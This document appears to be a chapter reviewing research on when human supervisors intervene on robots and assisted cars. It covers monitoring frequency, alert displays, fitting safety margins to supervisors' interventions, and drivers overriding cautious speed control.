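So far the supervisor has watched the robot the whole time. In practice, watching takes effort, and people have to decide how much of it to do. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) treats this decision as a game between a supervisor and a robot that delivers coffee and a parcel in an office. The robot can make two trips, which every possible supervisor would accept, or carry both items on one tray. Using one tray takes less work, but some supervisors would consider it unsafe because the coffee might spill on the parcel. Making two trips is much like keeping a wide margin, since the robot does extra work to satisfy the strictest supervisor it might have.

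In their example, the robot loses 17.80 points if it makes two trips. If it makes a single trip, it loses 13.54 points when nobody is watching and 26.54 when a supervisor who objects sees the trip under way and stops it. If that supervisor watches for a fraction *m* of the time, the robot loses 13.54 + 13*m* points on average from a single trip. This exceeds the loss from two trips once *m* is about a third, so watching more than that wastes the supervisor's time.

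The researchers asked 32 engineering graduate students to divide an hour between watching the robot and grading exam papers for pay in the game. The best choice was to watch for just under 20 minutes (0.327 of the hour). In the first of five trials, 18 students watched too much, 9 watched too little and 5 came close to the best choice. With feedback after each trial, their choices moved towards it. The optimum of about one third does not apply to ordinary supervision, because the robot in this game reduces its safety margin when nobody is watching and most machines do not. The initial tendency to watch too much may be more general.

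Checking too often can itself lead to false alarms. In the idealized supervisor model, each judgement brings new noise. If each glance had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten glances would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

This may partly explain why supervisors do badly with very few machines. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell had 24 participants watch simulated automated cars and hand any that needed help to another operator. The participants monitored best with five to seven cars and could cope with nine for a short time. With three, they tended to micro-manage, and escalated situations that the cars could have handled. Giving each supervisor fewer machines may therefore not reduce unnecessary interventions, even though it leaves more attention for each machine.

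Trust also affects how often supervisors watch. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) assume that a supervisor with more trust monitors the robot less often, and that one with less trust stops a surprising plan earlier. Their robot can therefore behave as the supervisor expects while trust is low, even if this is less efficient, and switch to more efficient but more surprising behaviour later. Applied to safety margins, this would mean starting with the margin the supervisor expects and narrowing it over time. The drawback is that a supervisor who has stopped watching makes no unnecessary interventions but also fails to notice when the robot needs help.

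### The missing alert

Displays also affect the decision to step in, sometimes in ways their designers do not expect. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) analysed a further part of their experiment with the 24 participants. Each participant completed four 15-minute trials, with fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars. The screen showed video from every car, a timer for how long it had been stationary, and a short text message giving the reason for the stop. A coloured border showed the car's estimate of the risk and normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for 10 seconds.

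The cars stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average. Most stops were distractors, such as a red light, that required no action from the participant. Others, which the researchers called "call dilemmas", averaged 51 seconds and were meant to prompt an intervention. In these, a car might request help, remain stopped after the light had turned green, or stop without explanation.

In each trial, Bogg and Birrell switched off the amber alert for one car's final stop. Half of these stops were distractors and half were call dilemmas. Participants intervened more often without the alert, in both the call dilemmas (*p* = 0.004) and the distractors (*p* = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more of the stops that needed attention.

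The instructions help to explain this, because participants had learned that amber meant the car had stopped but probably only for a while. The alert therefore partly reassured them, and without it they had reason to wonder whether the car had detected that it had stopped. They were in a similar position to a supervisor whose robot has not turned when most others would have. Bogg and Birrell add two psychological explanations, that people feel tension about an unfinished event and that they generally prefer acting to waiting.

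The stops without an alert always came last for the car concerned, so this order could explain some of the difference. The experiment also shows what happens when an expected signal goes missing, not what would happen if the display had never had one.

The longer a stop lasted, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. Distractors that provoked an intervention lasted 30 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for all distractors. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took about 45 seconds and gave the participant no sign of progress. One participant described starting to doubt, as such a stop went on, that it was deliberate.

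The idealized model of a supervisor does not explain this, because a stationary car in ordinary traffic is not about to hit anything. Distrust that builds over time explains it much better, although here the supervisor's evidence seems to come from an unexplained delay rather than a difference in driving style. A cautious car that stops often or waits a long time before moving off gives its remote supervisor more of these delays to worry about.

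### Showing what the machine has detected

If a supervisor steps in because the machine's movements give them too little information, engineers can show the rest on a screen without changing the margin. The robots in the simulation could have marked each obstacle they had detected without taking more time or longer routes. This might also help the robot in the doorway, whose usual gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 metres, because a supervisor who can see that it has detected the door frame has less reason for alarm.

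How well this works depends on how often the display is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it marks 95% of the obstacles a robot has detected and mistakenly marks 1% of those it has missed. With the simulation's miss rate of 20%, an unmarked obstacle has an 83% chance of having been missed, and a marked one about 0.3%. The supervisor can tell missed obstacles from detected ones before any robot has begun to turn.

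That would be more than enough in the simulation. If a crash is a hundred times as bad as an intervention, a sensible supervisor steps in when the chance that the robot has missed an obstacle is above about 1%. A display that wrongly marked 5% of missed obstacles would leave a 1.3% chance that the robot had missed a marked one, so the supervisor would keep removing marked obstacles. An early turn is stronger evidence, because a robot that is already steering round the box is also dealing with the danger. The supervisor can also see the turn in the movement they are already watching, without reading a label for each of nine machines.

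People can also rely on a display too much. In the study by Bogg and Birrell, participants intervened 92% of the time when a car displayed a request for help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. Following the message works very well when it is right, but the amber border reduced interventions in call dilemmas as well as in distractors, so the researchers call it "a double-edged sword". They recommend that a car confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure. This only works if the car can detect its own uncertainty, which a robot cannot do for a box it has failed to detect.

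Participants suggested more specific information, such as a view of the inside of the car or updates on passengers getting in and out. This would address the stops that caused most of the unnecessary interventions, but it would also give the operator more to read.

A display does much less to reduce preference overrides. In the accumulation model, explaining why the car is keeping 40 metres back doesn't change the spacing or the lateness, so the evidence for stepping in builds up at the same rate. Knowing the reason might make some drivers more patient, but a driver who already understands it and wants to go faster will still press the accelerator.

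## Fitting the margin to the supervisor, and a test of it

A robot can turn where the supervisor expects it to, instead of showing the supervisor what it has detected. To do this, it needs an estimate of the supervisor's safe set, which few people could write down. McPherson and colleagues estimated it from where a person intervenes. They then compared a robot using the fitted margin with one that had no margin and one that had a wide margin.

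### Estimating the margin from interventions

In the idealized model, a supervisor steps in when the internal value *V*_S falls to a personal margin μ, give or take some noise. The values at the moments of intervention should therefore cluster around μ. The difficulty is that nobody knows *V*_S, so the computer tries out several versions of it:

1. Engineers prepare a library of value functions *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, each for a robot with a different maximum turning rate.
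2. The person watches a robot drive towards an obstacle many times and steps in when it looks unsafe. The computer records the state *x*ⱼ of the robot at each of the *p* interventions.
3. For each candidate *V*ᵢ, the computer works out the value of every recorded state, then takes the mean and the variance: μ̂ = (1/*p*) Σ *V*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) and σ̂² = (1/*p*) Σ (*V*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) − μ̂)².
4. It calculates how likely those values are if the noise is normal with that mean and variance. The formula simplifies to *L*ᵢ = (2π*e*σ̂²)^(−*p*/2).
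5. It keeps the candidate with the largest *L*ᵢ, together with its μ̂ and σ̂.

Since *L*ᵢ depends only on σ̂² and the number of interventions, the most likely candidate is the one whose values vary least across the person's interventions.

Models of human choice often use the Boltzmann distribution, in which an option becomes exponentially more likely as its value rises. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that it would not work here because the value of a state rises with distance from the obstacle. The model would therefore predict that people step in as early and as far away as they can. A normal distribution instead puts most interventions near μ.

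A small example uses the supervisor described earlier, who wants a gap of 0.5 units and believes that the robot's turning circle has a radius of 6 units when it is really 3. The box again has a radius of 1. Suppose that the robot's path would miss the centre of the box by *b*, and that the robot still has a distance *a* to travel before it draws level with the centre. For a turning circle of radius *r*,

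*V* = √(*a*² + (*b* + *r*)²) − *r* − 1.

The table gives six invented interventions and their values under three candidates.

| *b* | *a* | Real turning rate (*r* = 3) | Half the rate (*r* = 6) | A third of the rate (*r* = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 1.66 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 4.2 | 1.16 | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.32 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
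| 1 | 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Mean (μ̂) | | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation (σ̂) | | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The values are closest together when the computer assumes half the real turning rate, so it keeps that candidate and estimates the margin as 0.50. Both estimates are correct for this supervisor. Half the real rate is nearly 100 times as likely as the full rate but less than twice as likely as a third of the real rate, so six interventions are too few to determine how sharply the person thinks the robot can turn. The robot's behaviour depends less on which of the two lower rates is right, since it would begin its turn towards the centre of the box at 4.5 units under one and 4.8 under the other.

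The method needs interventions from a variety of approaches. If the computer had only the two interventions with *b* = 0, the standard deviations would be 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13, and it would pick the weakest steering. This bias towards weak steering has nothing to do with the person's beliefs. It arises because coming 0.6 units closer changes the value less for a robot that steers badly, so the same scatter in distance produces a smaller scatter in value. Measuring the scatter in distance instead would make the three candidates tie on these two interventions, which is the correct result when every approach is head-on.

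### Why a perfect fit leaves no false positives

The proof by McPherson and colleagues that a supervisor without noise makes no false positives, which assumes an exact fit, runs as follows:

- Suppose that a robot has detected an obstacle. When it reaches the boundary of the supervisor's safe set, it steers as hard as necessary to stay inside.
- The supervisor therefore never sees that robot leave the safe set.
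- The supervisor steps in only when a robot leaves the safe set, so any robot that triggers an intervention has not detected the obstacle.
- None of the interventions is therefore a false positive.

The first step holds only if the real robot can do what the supervisor expects of it. It can if the supervisor underestimates its steering, because a robot that can turn with a radius of 3 units can also follow a curve with a radius of 6. But a supervisor who overestimates the steering, believing that the radius is 1.5 units, and wants a gap of 1.4 units would step in when the robot is 3.6 units from the centre of the box. If the robot begins its hardest turn there, it passes the box with a gap of only 0.69 units. The robot has detected the box and is safe, but the supervisor steps in because it comes closer than they accept.

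That supervisor meets the proof's formal condition of being conservative, because they would always step in while the robot could still be saved. The proof also requires that the supervisor not overestimate the robot's agility. McPherson and colleagues make that assumption, but in the step that chooses the candidates.

### What noise does

Real supervisors are noisy, so even a perfectly fitted robot has to act earlier than μ to avoid alarming them. Engineers can set it to act at μ + *z*σ, where they choose *z*. The table applies this to the fitted example, with μ = 0.50 and σ = 0.15.

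| Robot acts at | Share of interventions that come earlier than the turn | Head-on turn begins at |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 50% | 4.50 units |
| μ + σ | 16% | 4.75 units |
| μ + 2σ | 2.3% | 4.98 units |
| μ + 3σ | 0.1% | 5.22 units |

Each step moves the turn out by about a quarter of a unit, but the benefit shrinks quickly. The first step removes 34 false positives per 100 approaches, the second about 14 and the third about 2. These figures assume one judgement per approach.

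Acting at μ + 2σ is a reasonable choice if the estimate of σ is good, and it gives a consistent supervisor a narrower margin than an erratic one. The robot matches what the person wants up to μ, and the distance beyond that allows for the person's inconsistency. Reducing that inconsistency with a display or some practice might be more efficient than taking a longer route.

### The experiment

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on the simulated robots described earlier, with 12 participants aged 18 to 29. In the first phase, each participant drove a robot with the keyboard for one minute to learn how it moves. In the second, the participant watched a robot drive towards an obstacle and chose when to step in, and the computer fitted a margin to those choices. The library covered turning rates from zero to three times the real one. For one participant, shown as an example, the best candidate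 had three quarters of the real rate.

In the third phase, the participants supervised whole teams of robots. Every robot in a team used the same one of three settings:

- Standard, in which the robot acts at the boundary of its real safe set and so has no margin.
- Learned, the fitted margin, with the robot acting at μ̂.
- Conservative, which doubles the effective size of each obstacle.

Each participant compared all three pairs of settings and filled in a questionnaire after each pair. The researchers balanced the order of the comparisons and used six versions of the obstacle course, so that no setting benefited from an easier course. Participants earned points for completed trips, and every obstacle they removed made a new one appear elsewhere, so they could not win by clearing the screen.

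The main analysis covers 11 people. The researchers excluded anyone whose fitted margin would have let the robot act later than the Standard setting, which is probably why the twelfth person was left out.

| Setting | False positives per trial | Predicted, as a share of Standard | Observed, as a share of Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 55.4% | 58.3% |
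| Conservative | 4.68 | 29% | 37.3% |

Both margins significantly reduced false positives compared with Standard (*p* = 0.0328 for Learned and *p* < 0.01 for Conservative). The difference between Learned and Conservative was not significant.

The predictions came from the second phase. Participants had intervened 440 times, and in 397 of those cases the robot was still inside its real safe set. A Standard robot that had detected the obstacle would not yet have turned in any of these cases, so all 397 would have been false positives. The Conservative setting left 115 of these, or 29%. The researchers estimated the Learned figure instead of counting cases. They used 220, half of the 440 interventions, because a robot that acts at the mean should turn too late for half of the judgements.

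The close match for the fitted margin, 55.4% against 58.3%, is good evidence that the model captures something about when these people intervene, although it compares only two averages from the same 11 people. The wide margin produced 4.68 false positives per trial, more than the 3.6 the model predicted. Some interventions may have been unrelated to where the robots turned, for instance because the participant was guessing or had misread a crowded part of the screen. A constant one and a half such interventions per trial would explain most of the gap.

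In the remaining 43 interventions, about one in ten of those in the second phase, these participants intervened too late for even the robot's hardest turn to save it. The idealized supervisor never waits that long, so the participants were conservative on average but not in every intervention.

### What the experiment leaves open

The data did not confirm the researchers' other predictions, about trust, team performance and preference. Trust was not significantly higher with the fitted margin than with Standard (*p* = 0.21), though judging by its statistics, this comparison covered only 10 people. Participants showed no significant preference between the fitted and wide margins (*p* = 0.8). The researchers' only measure of strain was the number of interventions. They recorded trips and collisions as part of the score but report no comparison of either between the settings, so the time lost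 to the wide margin is unknown.

Eleven people is a small sample, and a real difference in trust or preference could easily have gone undetected.

McPherson and colleagues suggest that participants had no preference because they judged the robots by intelligibility, meaning how easy it was to avoid false positives, and cared less about short paths. This is plausible because both margins made the robots easier to read than Standard did, and a slightly longer path on a screen is hard to notice and loses the participant few points. But intelligibility alone would favour the wide margin, which had the lower false-positive average, so participants must also have missed that difference or weighed it against the longer paths if the explanation is right. The questionnaire included statements about interpretability that could have tested the explanation, but the researchers report no result for them.

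The fitted margins suggest a simpler reason. Three participants' margins produced paths much like those of the Standard setting. Another three had margins that produced paths much like those of the Conservative setting, so they were choosing between two similar options when they compared the fitted margin with the wide one. The other five had margins that made the robot start turning early and follow a gradual curve. These participants may have wanted information sooner rather than a wider gap.

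The fitted and wide margins also differ in the kind of caution, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of suiting the margin to the person. The Conservative setting enlarged the obstacle, while fitting changed the assumed steering and the level at which the robot acts. A better control would give each participant a margin fitted to somebody else. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from turning early in general, and there would be no need to collect data from each supervisor. The experiment had no such condition, so it shows that a fitted margin works better than no margin, but not that the personal fit was the reason.

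The experiment tested the fitted margin in its least cautious form, with robots acting at μ̂ and making no allowance for noise. Under the researchers' model, acting at μ̂ + 0.64σ̂ would have reduced false positives to 29% of the Standard count, the level predicted for the wide margin, and acting at μ̂ + σ̂ would have reduced them to about 18%. In the six-intervention example, an allowance of 0.64σ̂ means turning 0.16 units earlier. It is not known whether people would prefer such a robot, but the wide margin's lower average is no reason to give up on fitting.

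### When a fitted margin pays for itself

Scobee, who shared the lead authorship of the 2018 paper, proposes putting a cost on each false positive and weighing it against the longer paths that a wide margin produces. The experiment supplies one half of that calculation. The wide margin led to 2.63 fewer false positives per trial than the fitted one. If each takes 10 seconds of the supervisor's attention, an invented figure, the wide margin saves about 26 seconds a trial. The fitted margin is then the better choice only if the wide one delays the robots by more than 26 seconds. In general, it wins when

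extra delay > (cost of a false positive) × (false positives with the fitted margin − false positives with the wide margin).

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In the simulation, a person removes an obstacle with a click. If that takes only 2 seconds, the threshold drops to about 5 seconds. If a false positive takes 10 seconds and the supervisor's time is worth five times as much as a robot's, the threshold rises to more than two minutes of robot time.

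The wide margin should be clearly better on open ground. Doubling the size of a single box lengthened a trip of about 20 units by 0.3, which the simulated robots cover in a tenth of a unit of time. If that unit is a second, the robots would have to pass more than 260 boxes in a trial to lose 26 seconds.

Among shelves the result can be the opposite. In the earlier example, the margin slowed a robot with a short view from 2 to about 1.2 metres per second. Over 80 metres of aisle, which one robot could cover in a single trial, it loses about 27 seconds compared with a robot that has no margin. A robot with a fitted margin would also lose some time, so the difference between the two margins would be smaller. If the wide margin prevents the robot from passing through a doorway, that is enough to decide against the wide margin.

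These calculations treat the difference of 2.63 as real, but it was not statistically significant. The true saving may be close to zero, and the fitted margin would then be better wherever the wide one caused any noticeable delay. The same arithmetic can set *z*. At 10 seconds per false positive, moving from μ + 2σ to μ + 3σ saves about 21 seconds per 100 approaches, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.2 seconds to each approach.

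### Supervisors who expect too much

Fitting the margin to the supervisor becomes dangerous when the supervisor overestimates how sharply the robot can turn. A supervisor who believes that the turning circle has a radius of 1.5 units and accepts a gap of 0.1 will intervene when the robot is 2.12 units from the centre of the box. A robot that waited until then to turn would hit the box, because it has to begin its sharpest turn at 2.65 units.

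The fitted margin therefore needs a safety floor, a limit based on the robot's true dynamics that no amount of data from the supervisor can lower. McPherson and colleagues describe one that works during fitting. The library contains only candidates that are no more agile than the real robot, and the computer raises any negative estimate of μ to zero. In the experiment they left the library open and excluded people instead, which is acceptable in a study but not in a warehouse. Engineers could also put the floor in the controller, so that the robot turns as soon as it reaches either boundary:

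act when *V̂*(*x*) ≤ μ̂ or *V*(*x*) ≤ 0.

The second condition should include the allowance for delayed updates that Borquez calculated. It also has to use dynamics that are accurate where the robot works, because a minimum calculated for dry concrete is too low for wet concrete.

With this floor, the overconfident supervisor causes hardly any false positives, because the robot turns at 2.65 units and the supervisor would not have stepped in until 2.12. The risk is the obstacles that the robot misses. If the supervisor needs half a unit of time to react and remove a box, as in the earlier example, they have to decide by 2.5 units. Waiting until 2.12 means a crash, which no fitted margin can prevent. This supervisor needs practice with the robot's real turning circle, or a display.

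### Changing expectations and several supervisors

A fitted margin describes one person at one time. Scobee points out that supervisors may want less caution as they get to know the robots, and that the method can't detect this change. Once the robots turn at the fitted boundary, the supervisor has no chance to show that they would accept a closer pass. New interventions will reveal that a supervisor has become more nervous, but nothing will reveal that they have relaxed.

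Robots that fail to detect an obstacle do cross the boundary, but interventions on them are poor evidence of how much room the supervisor would accept. After working with fitted robots for a while, a supervisor learns where they normally turn and steps in as soon as one doesn't. The intervention then reflects what the supervisor has learned to expect from the robots. A fitted margin can therefore persist after the supervisor's preference has changed.

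One remedy is to repeat the second phase of the experiment from time to time, away from the real robots. Another is to let a robot turn slightly later on a few approaches, never beyond the safety floor, and see whether the supervisor objects. The second method causes some false positives, and the supervisor may resent robots that turn in different places for no visible reason.

Scobee also notes a more basic difficulty with this kind of data, which people produce only when they think something is going wrong. He therefore developed a second method that learns limits from people's successful behaviour. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the method compared their paths with those people take when nothing is in the way. It correctly inferred that something in the middle was off limits, though it missed some of the blocked squares and wrongly marked three free ones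 as blocked. Nobody has to be alarmed to produce such data, but people watching a robot pass a box may want it to leave a different amount of space than they would leave themselves.

A robot with several supervisors has to identify who is watching. In *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, McPherson (2022) stresses that each participant forecast danger differently, and margins in the experiment ranged from almost none to about the wide one. If supervisors work in shifts, the robots can switch margins at each handover. If several people watch at once, only the most cautious person's margin will reassure them all, so the fitted margin gets closer to the wide one as the group grows. Suppose supervisors' boundaries average 4 units from the centre of the box, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most cautious of three people will want the turn at about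 4.4 units on average, and the most cautious of ten at about 4.8.

### Later methods

The theses by Scobee and McPherson both report the 2018 experiment with the same numbers, so they do not count as replications, but they do take the idea further. McPherson identifies a weakness in turning exactly at the supervisor's boundary, because the person then learns only "at the last possible moment" that the robot is safe.

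McPherson proposes choosing movements for the evidence they give an observer. The observer weighs two explanations, that the robot is unaware of the obstacle (*H*₀) or that it is avoiding it (*H*₁). Every path has a cost under each explanation, written *J*₀ and *J*₁, and the observer finds a path less likely under an explanation the higher its cost. McPherson proves that the most convincing path minimises *J*₁ − *J*₀. Such a path makes much more sense for a robot that is avoiding the obstacle than for one that is unaware of it. To keep the robot from exaggerating its movements, he gives the task itself more weight by minimising (1 + α)*J*₁ − *J*₀.

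Suppose a late turn costs 10 under *H*₁ and 10.5 under *H*₀, while an early turn costs 11 under *H*₁ and 14 under *H*₀. The robot chooses the early turn as long as α is below 2.5. If α starts low and rises during the approach, the robot signals first and then continues with its task. This resembles the early, gradual curves that five participants' margins produced, and it doesn't require the robot to pass far from the obstacle.

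*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares feedback that people volunteered with feedback that the system requested. People gave more responses when asked, 9.2 on average against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental load. But volunteered feedback was a far better indicator of how safe they felt, although the size of this advantage is uncertain. This supports fitting a margin to interventions, which people start themselves, rather than replacing them with regular requests for ratings.

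A correction can also convey more than its timing. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), the person indicates a direction in which the robot should have moved, and the computer discards every candidate safety limit that conflicts with it. If each correction ruled out half of the candidates, ten would reduce 1,000 to about one. The researchers proved a limit on the number of corrections the method needs, and tested it with users in simulated games and on a real robot arm. The method can also report that none of its candidates fits, whereas McPherson and colleagues' library always returns a best candidate, even if it describes the person badly.

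Supervisors can also state a limit in words. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a robot that accepts commands such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A model trained on images and text finds the area in the camera picture. The computer adds the matching patch of floor to the keep-out set and recalculates the value function, starting from the old one to save time. On a real robot, only this method, of the three tested, kept out of the taped area and still reached the goal. The trip took 26.2 seconds, compared with 17.6 for a robot that drove through the tape.

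The width of the margin depended on the wording of the command. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times the size of the true one, while "exercise station" produced one four times too large, covering most of the room. Recalculating the zone took 3 seconds in one test, and a robot that received the command close to the mat could not avoid it completely. Santos and colleagues measured how the robot moved, but not whether people trusted it more or intervened less.

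The method adds each new limit to the known physical ones, which always stay in force. This sets a minimum level of safety, but it also means the method can only make the robot more cautious. For example, a supervisor can tell the robot to stay off the rug, but can't tell it that it may pass closer to the box.

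## Drivers who override cautious automation

A driver who finds an assisted car too cautious can press the gas pedal, and many do so often. Schwager and colleagues lent Porsche employees test cars with the company's speed-control function, and the employees commuted in them for a week in south-western Germany. The drivers were told to use the function as much as possible and to intervene whenever they felt the need. The usable data, from 17 of the 26 participants, cover 165 drives, 4,334 km and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes.

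### What the commuters corrected

An intervention here means using a pedal, switching the function off or changing its set speed with a lever. The table lists the reasons for intervening, with each driver weighted equally.

| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Preference: speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Preference: speed at a curve, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Preference: when to speed up or slow down for a new limit | 10.3% |
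| Preference: how strongly to accelerate | 2.3% |
| Preference: behaviour behind another car | 1.1% |
| Traffic that the function was not built to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong data from the sensors or the map | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

In roughly five in six preference overrides, the driver wanted the car to go faster, speed up sooner or slow down later. These overrides make up about 44% of all interventions.

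Much of the caution that drivers overrode came from the function keeping to the speed limit. About 85% of the adjustments on straight roads took the car above the limit, usually slightly. Other drivers sped up before reaching a sign that raised the limit, whereas the function waits until it has passed the sign. Together, these two groups account for about 29% of all interventions and more than half of the preference overrides.

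Drivers rarely complained about the distance to the car in front. Most of these complaints concerned stop-and-go traffic, where drivers found the function "too sluggish". The 1.1% figure probably understates how much drivers cared about the gap, because they could also shorten it with a separate setting, and the researchers did not analyse those changes.

Drivers also differed a great deal. Two of the 17 never raised the set speed above the limit. Six made over 80% of the corrections that delayed braking for a lower limit. Making the function brake later for everyone would please those six but probably annoy most of the others, who seemed satisfied with it as it was.

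### Braking for the wrong car

A car can also slow down for a danger that does not exist. The Porsche function uses radar and a camera to identify the car to follow, and mistakes in doing so caused 7.0% of interventions. In 22.3% of these cases, the function had chosen the wrong target, such as a car parked at the roadside. In another 24.0%, it was still following a car that had turned off or changed lanes. If the same shares hold for the 207 cases in the raw count, drivers corrected this kind of needless slowing about 96 times, or once every 45 km.

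In nearly all the remaining cases, the function made the opposite error and failed to detect a car ahead or lost track of it. Engineers cannot easily reduce one error without increasing the other, because making the function more likely to treat an object as a car in its path means it will miss fewer cars but slow down for more parked ones.

Automation may slow for a parked car because it has wrongly placed the car in its lane, not because it keeps a wide margin. The driver presses the accelerator in either case, so a system that treats every press as a wish for more speed could learn to drive faster at a spot where somebody once parked.

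These figures cover slowing in normal traffic. Automatic emergency braking brakes much harder and for less time, so a false alarm may be over before the driver can override it, and a count of overrides would then miss it.

### Overrides and satisfaction

At the end of the week, nine of the 17 drivers were satisfied with the function, six were neutral and two were dissatisfied. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less.

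Drivers who intervened more times per minute tended to be less satisfied (rank correlation −0.60, *p* = 0.011). The correlation was −0.53 (*p* = 0.029) for interventions in situations that the function was designed to handle. For other interventions, such as braking at a red light, it was −0.32 and not significant (*p* = 0.22). Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more lenient about limits they know the function has.

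That is plausible, but 17 drivers are too few to establish that the two kinds of intervention differ in their effect. The researchers also tested eight possible influences on satisfaction, and none of the results would remain statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The correlation also doesn't show whether frequent overriding annoys drivers or drivers who already dislike the function override it more. A better test is to change the function and see whether the same drivers become more satisfied.

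### A car that learns from its driver's corrections

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a version of the function that learns a driver's preferred speeds along a route. It learns them separately for each place because an analysis of the commuting data had shown that drivers regularly intervened at certain curves but not at similar ones.

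Simply replaying the driver's correction would not work well, because people react late and then overreact. The algorithm therefore processes a pedal correction in four steps:

1. It stretches the correction backwards along the road so that it begins earlier. A point at distance *d* moves to *d*′ = *d* − 0.5 × (*d*ₑ − *d*), where *d*ₑ is the point at which the correction ended. The start moves back by at most three seconds of driving, and by less near sharp curves.
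2. It adjusts the speeds so that the stretched correction joins the speed the car was actually doing at the new starting point.
3. It averages the result with the speed that the function had planned.
4. It smooths the averaged speeds with a filter.

Suppose the function plans a steady 70 km/h and the driver presses the gas pedal from 200 to 300 metres along the road, reaching 90 km/h at 250 metres. The stretched correction begins at 150 metres and still ends at 300. The 90 km/h point moves to 225 metres, and averaging reduces the speed there to 80. On the next drive, the car will do about 80 km/h there by itself.

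Averaging the automation's speed with the driver's suits a driver who overshoots by a factor of two. If the automation chose 70 km/h and a driver who wanted 80 briefly reached 90, the next drive is at 80. A driver who wanted 90 also gets 80, and has to press the pedal again on each drive to get 85 and then 87.5. The difference halves every time but never quite disappears. The algorithm adopts changes to the set speed in full, because a driver who moves the lever has chosen an exact speed.

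Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tested the function in a moving simulator, on a 4.5 km rural road that takes about three and a half minutes to drive. After two practice drives, they made three drives with the original function and then three with the adaptive one. In the last drive of each set, they had to not intervene so that they could experience the function's final behaviour.

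| | Original function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time under pedal interventions | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time with a set speed changed by the driver | 39.76% | 12.42% (new changes only) |
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Thirty-four participants rated the adaptive function higher overall, three rated the two equally, and six preferred the original.

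The fall in intervention time from 54.68% to 22.97% exaggerates the change because of how the researchers counted set-speed changes. With the original function, a driver who moves the lever once to add 5 km/h counts as intervening for as long as the higher speed lasts. The adaptive function repeats the change on the next drive, and the researchers then count only new changes. The car travels at the same speed as before, but the recorded intervention time drops to zero. This fairly shows that the driver did not have to act again, but it is a poor measure of effort because moving the lever takes only a moment. Time under pedal interventions avoids the problem, and it fell by 46%, compared with 58% for the combined figure.

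The fixed order of the drives also makes the results harder to interpret. The adaptive function had to learn from drives with the original one, so all participants tried the original first and had driven the same road five times before they reached the adaptive function. Practice may have made them more comfortable and less inclined to intervene. It could also have made them intervene more, because the pre-tests for the commuting study found that people drive more cautiously on unfamiliar roads and correct a function more once they know it. The participants had also heard that the functions adjust to drivers' preferences in some way, which may have raised their expectations.

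More drives with the original function would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Drives with speeds learned from someone else would have shown whether fitting the speeds to each driver mattered. McPherson and colleagues' experiment on fitted margins also lacked this comparison.

Participants complained most often that the adaptive function gave no explanation for its behavior. It could drive faster or slower than the displayed speed because of a correction the driver had made on an earlier drive. For this reason, several people who preferred its speeds still rated the original function higher overall. The adaptive function also learned from accidental corrections, which drivers found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues propose that a version for real roads should first identify the reason for each intervention and learn only from those a driver makes consistently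 at the same place.

A system that learns from the driver may also learn to speed. The original function never exceeds the speed limit, so some of the improvement probably came from letting the car do so, but the researchers do not separate this part from the rest. Based on the commuting data, a version that kept to the limit would leave about 29% of interventions unresolved, though it could still take roundabouts faster or accelerate more strongly out of a turn. Engineers could treat the limit like the safety floor under a fitted margin, so that a driver's corrections could raise the car's speed to the limit but not above it.

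### Takeovers against the clock

In the simulator experiment by Zhong and colleagues, participants imagined driving to a work meeting. They followed another car along a highway with roadworks and earned a cash bonus for arriving safely in under three minutes. They lost part of it for arriving late and all of it for crashing or speeding. Each participant drove once by hand, then once with aggressive and once with conservative automation, which they could switch on or off with a button.

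The drivers took over from the conservative automation 19 times and from the aggressive automation 15 times. The number of drives behind these figures is unclear. The paper reports 34 takeovers in 48 automated drives, a rate of 71%. But 48 participants with two automated drives each should have produced 96 drives, which would make the rate 35%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It also reports that 44 drives remain after excluding five of the 48, but 43 should remain.

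The experiment shows that drivers override both conservative and aggressive automation, but not that they override conservative automation more often. A difference of four takeovers could easily be chance on either count.

Many of the takeovers came 30 to 50 seconds into the measured part of the drive, when traffic was speeding up again after a slowdown and a driver with a deadline had the most reason to be impatient with a hesitant car. But taking over to save time may delay both the driver and the cars behind. In the typical cases the paper presents, the car slowed sharply when the driver took control and then fell behind where it would have been under automation. When the researchers simulated five more cars behind it, the disturbance grew as it passed from one to the next.

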